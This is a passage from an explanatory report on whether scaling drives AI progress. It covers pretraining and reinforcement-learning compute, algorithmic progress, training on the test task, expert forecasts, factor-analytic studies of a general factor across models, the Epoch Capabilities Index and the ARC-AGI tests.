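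GPT-4.5's benchmark results are consistent with scaling still working, although some people concluded from the model that it had stopped. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, an early form of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. By the paper's central estimate, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 when nothing else changes, so GPT-4.5 gained at least as much as its extra compute would suggest. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, reached a similar conclusion by extrapolating from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes. GPT-4.5 was disappointing because o1-mini (2.16) and o1 (2.28) had already done better by other means. A data analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes OpenAI also thought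 it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 2.65, though Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5. Until late 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. According to Epoch, the new reasoning methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a developer using these methods could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had taken $200 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

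These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research computing, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch also expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would reach the same level in eight months. Further growth would then require a bigger total budget, so Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

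### How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raise scores

In the usual method of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several answers to each problem, often 16, and a program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes answers that score above the average for that problem more probable and those below it less probable, in proportion to the difference. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

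Models trained this way tend to reason at greater length. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps lets it do more computation, build on earlier results and detect mistakes. Developers can also run a model many times on the same problem. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when another program chose the answer it ranked highest among 1,000. GPT-4o, which didn't have this training, solved 12%. The three o1 scores come from the same model, so a score is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the test-time compute.

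Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) measuring them, and fitted this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R is the share of answers that are right after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share before it.
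- A is the ceiling that the share approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It reaches 0.4 after 10,000 hours, 0.5 after 30,000 and 0.56 after 90,000, so each tripling of compute adds less than the one before. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

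The ceiling depends on the method and on the model. Calculating the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a higher ceiling and, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining scale therefore still helps, because reinforcement learning starts from a more capable model. Khatri's team measured R on 1,000 mathematics problems, and easier or harder problems would have given a different value, so the ceiling isn't a limit on intelligence.

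How far these gains extend beyond the training problems is much less predictable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tests of other subjects, one got better and the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues also found that training often raised the chance of solving a mathematics problem on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The two results are compatible. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. It will almost certainly solve both within 1,024 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other, its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%, but it solves only one of the two problems no matter how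 many times it tries.

This suggests that reinforcement learning partly selects among methods a model already has. The drop in the Qwen model's average number of distinct methods per question, from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after, fits this. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model, though 16 attempts are too few to show that a method was new. On one planning task, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts also rose from 34% to 51%. These experiments used short training runs on small models, and leading developers train on a much wider range of tasks.

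### Algorithmic progress

Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated it with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b covers everything else that makes a model better. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from families of Llama models, within which Meta had changed little except scale. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

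The plausible range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The estimate is very sensitive to k, because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold annual improvement, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold one. A lower k means that compute contributes less, so more of the observed gain must have come from something else. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. The equation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they didn't have the data to test.

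### Training on the test task

Since b covers everything except compute, it includes any preparation for the kinds of question in the benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the model needn't have seen any of the test questions. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text, or choose the text that gives the best benchmark scores.

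One study compared 56 pretrained models ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than the older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the gap disappeared. The apparent progress since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

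A further experiment suggests that newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but didn't know more. On two other benchmarks, ARC (a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when testers checked which answer a model rated the most probable continuation of the question. When Dominguez-Olmedo's team rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with lettered options, the newer models did better than older ones. On MMLU itself, the newer models' lead disappeared when the team removed the letters.

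The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach some mathematics as well as the format of the test. If so, the newer models were better at school mathematics, and the extra training let the older ones catch up. The newer models' advantage would still be a narrow gain that developers had trained for directly, which is weak evidence of general ability. The study also predates reasoning models, so it doesn't show how much of their lead comes from such training.

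### The best score at a given amount of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the best models at each level of pretraining compute, because the average model may reflect careless post-training. Using about 7,000 models with downloadable weights, they estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each compute level. At 10^24 FLOP, this score was 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

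They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If the boundary hasn't moved, 2% of the newer models should exceed it. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the proportion that did was within 2 percentage points of this. This is a loose test, because 4% would pass despite being twice the expected proportion, and each period after the first lasted only three months. But the boundaries also held for most tasks when Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 further models, released up to March 2026. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models scored well above the old boundary.

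Size also mattered more on some benchmarks than on others. Over the whole period, the best score expected of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hard MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Post-training explains part of the difference, because pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro and far below it in mathematics. Scale probably explains some of it too, because the boundary for mathematics moved mainly at high levels of compute, and a recent 13-billion-parameter model was usually trained on far more text than an old one.

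This and GPT-4.5's results on SimpleQA and AIME suggest that pretraining scale still largely determines how much a model knows, while its score in mathematics depends heavily on what developers do after pretraining.

### Whether scale is enough

Researchers who think scale is enough no longer mean only scaling up pretraining. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he has believed since 2017 that computation, plenty of good data, long training and a suitable objective matter far more than clever new methods. On this view, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are further ways of turning computation into ability. The best argument for this view is that when gains from pretraining became expensive, developers found cheaper ways to improve the models without replacing their basic design, and the models went on to solve research-level problems that had seemed far out of reach.

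This wider claim is hard to refute for the same reason Rushing and Gomez-Lavin gave about the narrower one. Reinforcement learning for reasoning took years of research before it worked well on language models. If every such discovery counts as scale once developers apply a lot of compute to it, no result could show that gains required a new idea as well as scale.

Ilya Sutskever, who once made the case for next-token prediction, now thinks something is missing. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, with much bigger computers. He argues that models generalise far worse than people, though he doesn't claim that more scale would be useless. A model may excel in programming contests, yet when a user asks it to fix a bug, it introduces a second one, and when asked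 to fix that, it brings back the first. He suspects that developers choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text is the wrong starting point. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received as text. He wants systems that learn from video how the world behaves and plan by predicting the results of their actions. His comparison depends on counting raw signals from the eye, most of which are redundant, and people born blind also become generally intelligent. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data and also need explicit symbols and rules. Recent successes in mathematics are strong evidence that such models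 can solve hard new problems, but weaker evidence against Marcus's recommendation, since many current systems write and run programs, which is a way of using symbols and rules.

### What surveys of experts add

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025), and about 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the survey had 475 participants, of whom 67% worked in universities and 53% in North America. Participants chose which themes to answer, and only 36% answered the one on *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI theme, the 76% represents about 130 people.

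The wording is also ambiguous, because someone who expected AGI to come from reinforcement learning on language models could have counted that as either scaling a current approach or a new one. Work on the report ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were just appearing.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts when AGI will arrive, not whether scale will produce it. In 2025 the panel included 76 computer scientists, just over half of them professors, and 76 people from the AI industry, according to the institute's introduction to the panel. In spring 2026 the institute defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median answer was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming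 that they do, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) in 2047.

A forecast of how a panel will vote is different from the probability that an event will happen. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. Its first report treated the answers as probabilities, which it corrected after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 30% for rapid progress, because they expect 30% of the panel to choose it.

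Forecasters also have a record of underestimating AI progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert on the institute's current panel is substantially underestimating progress as well.

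Surveys can show what a defined group of people believed at a certain time and, if repeated, how quickly they change their minds. They can't settle whether scale is enough, because the respondents have mostly seen the same public evidence and their agreement adds little to it. The respondents' record of forecasting benchmark results is a reason to give less weight to their later dates, but not to shift every forecast by the same number of years, because developers can train directly for a mathematics contest, whereas the institute's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, including those for which nobody has written a test.

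## Statistical studies across many models: is there a general factor?

Comparing a few models on a few benchmarks can't show whether ability is general, because the better model may only be better at the tasks tested. Researchers have analysed the scores of dozens of models together, and in one case thousands, using methods psychologists developed to study people.

### Spearman's finding in people

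In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, g, contributes to performance on all of them. Later researchers found the same pattern across tests as different as vocabulary, memory and spatial puzzles. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means that scores show no tendency to rise together and 1 means that they rise exactly in step.

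The correlations don't prove that he was right. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that different tests may correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose a mind has 100 unrelated skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6, even though no general ability exists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore separates g as a statistical pattern, which is well established, from g as the cause of that pattern, which psychologists still dispute.

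One underlying ability may make some language models better at everything, or the better models may have learned more separate skills.

### From a table of scores to a factor

Factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, then looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations. A benchmark's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If two benchmarks share only one general factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings on it.

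One example is Ilić and Gignac's data from 591 models. The tests include GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and two tests from MMLU, one on algebra, statistics and econometrics and the other on European history. In another test, Winogrande, a model chooses which of two words completes a sentence.

| | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics | European history |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics | 0.80 | | |
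| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | |
| Winogrande | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

This calculation uses the first three tests and leaves out Winogrande. The square of GSM8K's loading is the product of its correlations with the other two tests, divided by the correlation between those two: 0.80 × 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.68. The loading is the square root, 0.82. The same method gives 0.82 for history and 0.97 for MMLU mathematics. Each squared loading is the proportion of the variance in that test that the factor accounts for, and the three average 77%. A model's position on the factor is an average of its scores, with more weight on tests with higher loadings.

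Three tests can't show whether one factor is enough, because we can nearly always find three loadings that reproduce three positive correlations. With a fourth test, we can check. If the general factor is all that links these tests, we should get the same loading for Winogrande whichever test we calculate it from. We get 0.84 from GSM8K, 0.75 from mathematics and 1.04 from history. The last value is impossible, because a loading is the correlation between a test and the factor, and no correlation can be greater than 1. Winogrande and history must therefore share something besides the general factor, perhaps the need to read carefully.

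Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which also reduces the table to a few dimensions but doesn't set aside any of the variance as error specific to one test. For the first three tests, the main component accounts for 84% of the variance and the factor for 77%, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable. Small sets of tests also give high percentages. Even with four completely uncorrelated tests, the main component would account for 25%.

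### One factor or several

Ilić and Gignac took their scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in March 2024. They removed near-duplicates, which left 591 of 3,862 models, and used 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people it usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

They expected to find four narrower abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory beneath the general factor, but that statistical model failed because it implied a negative variance for two of them. They then tried other structures until one fitted acceptably, with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Because they chose this structure after seeing the data, it needs testing on other language models.

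The figure of 66% probably overstates how general the factor is. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Scores on MMLU's mathematics questions correlated more strongly with scores on its health questions (0.86) than with scores on GSM8K, another mathematics test (0.80). A general ability could explain that, but so could skill at multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this skill accounts for a large part of newer models' advantage on MMLU. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions on which models with higher total scores did no better, which tends to strengthen correlations.

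They called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it represents intelligence or achievement. Gignac had argued in earlier work that intelligence requires success at new tasks, and that language models may instead show achievement, like students who have studied the material on the exam. Factor analysis can't settle this, because tests of achievement can produce a general factor too. For example, pupils who get good marks in history also tend to get good marks in chemistry.

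An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 models: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that these factors fit the data less well than the usual standard requires, which Burnell's team had expected with so few models. Finding three factors does not rule out a general one, because researchers can often describe the same data either as several related factors or as one general factor with narrower ones beneath it. Here, comprehension correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43).

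Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using results from Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, so they adapted three tests that psychologists give to people:

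- In Raven's matrices, the model works out the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid.
- In a test of spatial working memory, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes it has already ruled out.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it has to discover from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and to notice when the rule changes without warning.

Ten models took these tests, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. This is some evidence that the general factor extends to tasks that look very different. But when the matrices were images, the correlation with the benchmark average was only 0.09. That could mean that visual reasoning is largely separate from general ability, or it could be chance, since with only ten models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68.

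Other results from the study make chance a less likely explanation. Models did worse with images than with text on all three tests. On one version of the working memory test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it got a written description along with the image, although the text added no information. A set of mostly text benchmarks would miss this weakness and make ability look more uniform than it is.

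### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed as models have developed. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, so his core analysis covers only 19 models and five benchmarks. The main component accounted for 90% of the variance.

Part of this correlation comes from progress over time. If every new model is better at everything than the last, all the benchmarks will correlate, whatever causes the improvement. Krakauer therefore subtracted the score predicted from each model's release date. The main component still accounted for 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Models that scored higher than their release date predicted on one benchmark also tended to do so on the others.

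Krakauer then analysed separate periods, using four benchmarks. The share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% among seven from the following six months, and to 64% among four later ones, including the first reasoning models. He thinks the share fell because developers at first all followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, then began to specialise.

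These samples are too small to establish a decline. The average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 between the first two periods. For a single pair of benchmarks, a drop of that size with so few models is less than one standard error, and averaging over six overlapping pairs reduces the error only slightly. Krakauer considers the second dimension that seems to appear in the last period unconfirmed, because four models are too few for a proper test.

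Correlations can also fall when models become more alike. Suppose two tests each measure the same ability plus independent error with a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 9 across the models, the tests' correlation is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the variance of ability is only 2, the correlation is 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67, even though the tests still measure the same ability and no model has specialised. Benchmarks near their ceiling also lower correlations, because their scores hardly vary.

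Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks were negative after he removed the main component. He reads this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But removing the component makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on at least one other. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

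The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with GPQA, as did school word problems with programming. This suggests that there are some narrower abilities beneath the general factor, though 19 models is a small sample for identifying them.

### How much of the factor is scale

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and parameter count in 577 models. Size therefore accounted for about 29% of the variance in the factor, which is too little for it to replace a test of general ability. Scores on the factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. The narrower factor for knowledge and reading had almost no linear correlation with size (0.11).

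Parameter count is only one part of scale, though, and models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. Ruan and colleagues dealt with differences between model families in their observational scaling laws (2024), which Kearns describes. They used the scores of 77 existing models on seven benchmarks instead of training new models. Principal component analysis reduced the seven scores to three capability dimensions, and the first accounted for about 80% of the variance.

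Ruan's team assumed that each capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a starting point and slope that differ between model families. A family with good training data can therefore get more ability from the same compute. The score on a further task then follows an S-shaped curve as the capabilities increase. After fitting that curve to weaker models, the team could predict stronger models' scores on complex tasks more accurately than they could from compute or parameter count, including on some tasks where scores apparently jump suddenly.

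Kearns objects to both approaches. Factor models contain no term for size, so the effect of size may appear as an ability. Observational scaling laws account for scale but ignore measurement error, because principal component analysis treats the peculiarities of each benchmark as part of a model's capability. For instance, confusing wording in one task would distort the estimates.

The alternative that Kearns proposes, the structured capabilities model, has two steps:

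capability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

transformed task score = sum of (loading × capability) + task error

In the first step, model size partly determines each of five capabilities. In the second, these capabilities influence the task scores, and each task has its own error. The transformation accounts for lucky guesses and the S-shaped relation between capability and score.

Kearns fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 language models with downloadable weights on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the set of difficult BIG-bench tasks on which Codex had been tested. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted. Size therefore explains some of the tendency for models that do well on one task to do well on others, but leaves much of it unexplained.

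An ordinary factor model of the same data had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns regards this factor as a proxy for size, but size explained only 47% of its variance. The structured model instead had three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than the separation of size from ability, seems to be the reason that no single factor dominated. All three factors also remained correlated with size.

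Kearns tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time and estimating each language model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out task to learn how they depended on those capabilities, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the observational method and 3.56 for parameter count alone.

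The difference between the structured and observational methods is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task on which both did badly. The structured method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, which could easily happen by chance. Both methods beat parameter count by a much larger margin, which is more important here. A model's scores on other tasks predict its score on a new one far better than its size does, at least when all the tasks come from the same collection.

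### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can also use a general dimension to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index by applying item response theory to whole benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as one question with its own difficulty and discrimination (*a*), so the logistic formula gives a model's expected score instead of its chance of a correct answer. It then finds the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best fit all the available scores.

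Suppose *a* is 1 for both an easy and a hard benchmark. An old model scores 50% on the easy one. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, and the newest scores 88% on the hard one. A score of 88% corresponds to a capability about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so the newest model is about 4 units above the old model, although the two models took no test in common.

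The index has no fixed maximum, because a harder benchmark can always extend it, and it needs no human baseline. But if a model got full marks on every available benchmark, the index would give only a lower bound on its ability.

The index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that one model is a certain percentage more capable than another. GPT-5 scores 19% higher than GPT-4 on the current scale, but it scored 66% higher (2.65 versus 1.60) in the early version that Ho and colleagues published.

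The index rose by 16.5 points from GPT-4 to o1 and by 17 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show that ability grew by about the same amount both times, because the spacing between scores depends on the shape of the curve that Epoch chose. On the logistic curve with *a* equal to 1, a model that improves from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has made two equal steps. With another common S-shaped curve, which approaches 100% faster than it leaves zero, the second step is only about three-quarters the size of the first. We can't determine the right spacing from benchmark scores alone, because if we stretch one part of the capability scale and reshape the curves to match, the predicted scores stay the same.

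Even if we knew the right curve, equal steps would only mean equal improvements in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and those improvements also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When reasoning models appeared, benchmark writers had good reason to produce more tests of reasoning. If such tests make up a growing part of the index, it will give more weight to what the newest models do best, and progress may seem to speed up even if a fixed set of tests would show a steady rise. Epoch estimated that growth had nearly doubled after April 2024, about when developers were turning to reasoning models. The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances between them, though the order of two close models can also change with the mix of benchmarks.

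### From a general factor to general intelligence

A general factor describes differences between models, so it can't show how capable they are. The models Ilić and Gignac studied averaged only 18% on GSM8K, yet the general factor was stronger than it usually is in people. If every model got full marks on every test, there would be no differences to analyse and therefore no general factor, even though the models would be much more capable.

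For the same reason, a factor can't reveal an ability that all models lack. In Hendrycks and colleagues' profiles, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. If every model in a study scored zero on a memory test, the test wouldn't correlate with any other test or affect the factor, however serious the limitation was.

The models also aren't a random sample from a natural population. Developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, and often build one model from another. Ilić and Gignac's last filter for duplicates compared names and parameter counts, which can't show whether two models started from the same pretrained model. The 591 models may therefore provide much less independent evidence than 591 people would.

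Developers also try to improve many skills at once, and those with more money can improve more of them. Large, rich countries tend to win many Olympic medals in both swimming and athletics because they can train people for both, which doesn't mean that a good swimmer must be a good runner. Similarly, a developer that can afford good training data for mathematics can probably afford it for law and programming, and its models' scores in all three will rise together even if the skills have nothing in common.

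People also choose which tests go into the analysis. A benchmark becomes popular when it distinguishes between current models and measures something customers or researchers care about, and developers then train for it. This selection and training make strong correlations between test scores more likely than they would be in a random sample of all possible mental tasks.

A defender of the general factor can reply that its cause matters less than whether it predicts how models will do on new tasks. This is a good reply, though a limited one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that a single scale loses information when abilities are weakly correlated, but these correlations are strong, so a single number loses much less here. A factor can also help evaluators spot suspicious results. If a model's other scores suggest it will get 60% on a benchmark and it gets 90%, they have reason to look for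 contamination or special training.

The strength of this reply depends on how new the tasks are. Kearns predicted tasks from the same collection, in the same multiple-choice format. Haznitrama and colleagues used tasks that differed more, and found a strong correlation for their three tests together but almost none for matrices shown as images. In people, g also predicts school results and job performance, which psychologists measure separately from the tests. None of these studies checked whether the factor in language models predicts how well the models do people's jobs, which would be a much harder test than another benchmark.

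## Tests of learning something new

Scores on familiar tests can predict scores on similar ones, but they are weak evidence of how a model will handle a task unlike anything in its training. Researchers can test this by giving the model a few examples of an unfamiliar rule and checking whether it can apply the rule to a new case. Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test this way in 2019, because practice should help much less with a newly invented rule than with a known task.

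The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. It has released three versions.

### A puzzle to solve

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows between two and six pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the candidate has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is one pair from a puzzle in the public training set, with # for a coloured cell and a dot for a black one:

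```
Input      Output
# . #      # . # . . . # . #
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
. # .      . # . . . . . # .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . # . # . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . # . . . .
```

The candidate must then produce the output for this grid:

```
# . #
# . #
# # .
```

In the example, a copy of the whole input replaces each coloured cell, and a block of nine black cells replaces each black cell. The new grid has six coloured cells, so the answer is a 9-by-9 grid containing six copies of the new grid, arranged in the same pattern as those cells.

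Solving an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle requires only basic notions such as shape and position, not language or factual knowledge. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of the test.

### Pretraining, reasoning and the first two versions

Scores on these puzzles rose very slowly as pretrained models grew larger. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. Even GPT-4.5, with its much larger pretraining run, reached only about 10% in 2025. Over the same period, models nearly saturated MMLU.

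The low scores show that more pretraining was not enough for a model to do well when it answers without reasoning at length. *ARC-AGI-3* explains the scores by saying that pretrained models can only memorise patterns in their training data and interpolate between them. The scores don't prove this, because a language model receives each grid as a long string of digits, and some failures may come from difficulty in seeing columns and shapes.

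Reasoning models did much better. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much test-time compute. OpenAI hadn't set a price for the model, so ARC Prize estimated the cost of the larger run, first at roughly $3,000 per puzzle and later at roughly $30,000. OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public training puzzles, so the result wasn't a clean test of how a reasoning model handles an unfamiliar format. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 used far less computation and scored about 53%.

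ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. Scores fell almost to zero. eWeek reported 0.3% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 0.0% for Claude 3.7. Part of the fall came from greater difficulty rather than greater novelty, since people also need about ten times as long for these puzzles. Sixteen months later the best models were scoring above 90%:

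| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | about 10% | about 1% | – |
| o3, released version (2025) | about 53% | about 3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | over 90% | over 90% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

*ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version, states that it should not be possible to prepare for any of the tasks in advance. ARC Prize now believes that developers have prepared their models anyway, intentionally or not. The private puzzles used for official scores had different rules from the public ones but were of the same general kind. A developer can have a model invent more puzzles of that kind, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Once a model has trained on millions of these puzzles, few rules in the private set will be new to it.

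ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without naming the test or mentioning colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits. This shows that the model had learned from ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show how much that raised its score, because the model could have learned the colours from the public puzzles and the many discussions of them that have been online since 2019.

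### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers took several steps to make the games hard to prepare for. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones are harder and mostly rely on different mechanics. To check that two games were distinct, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common.

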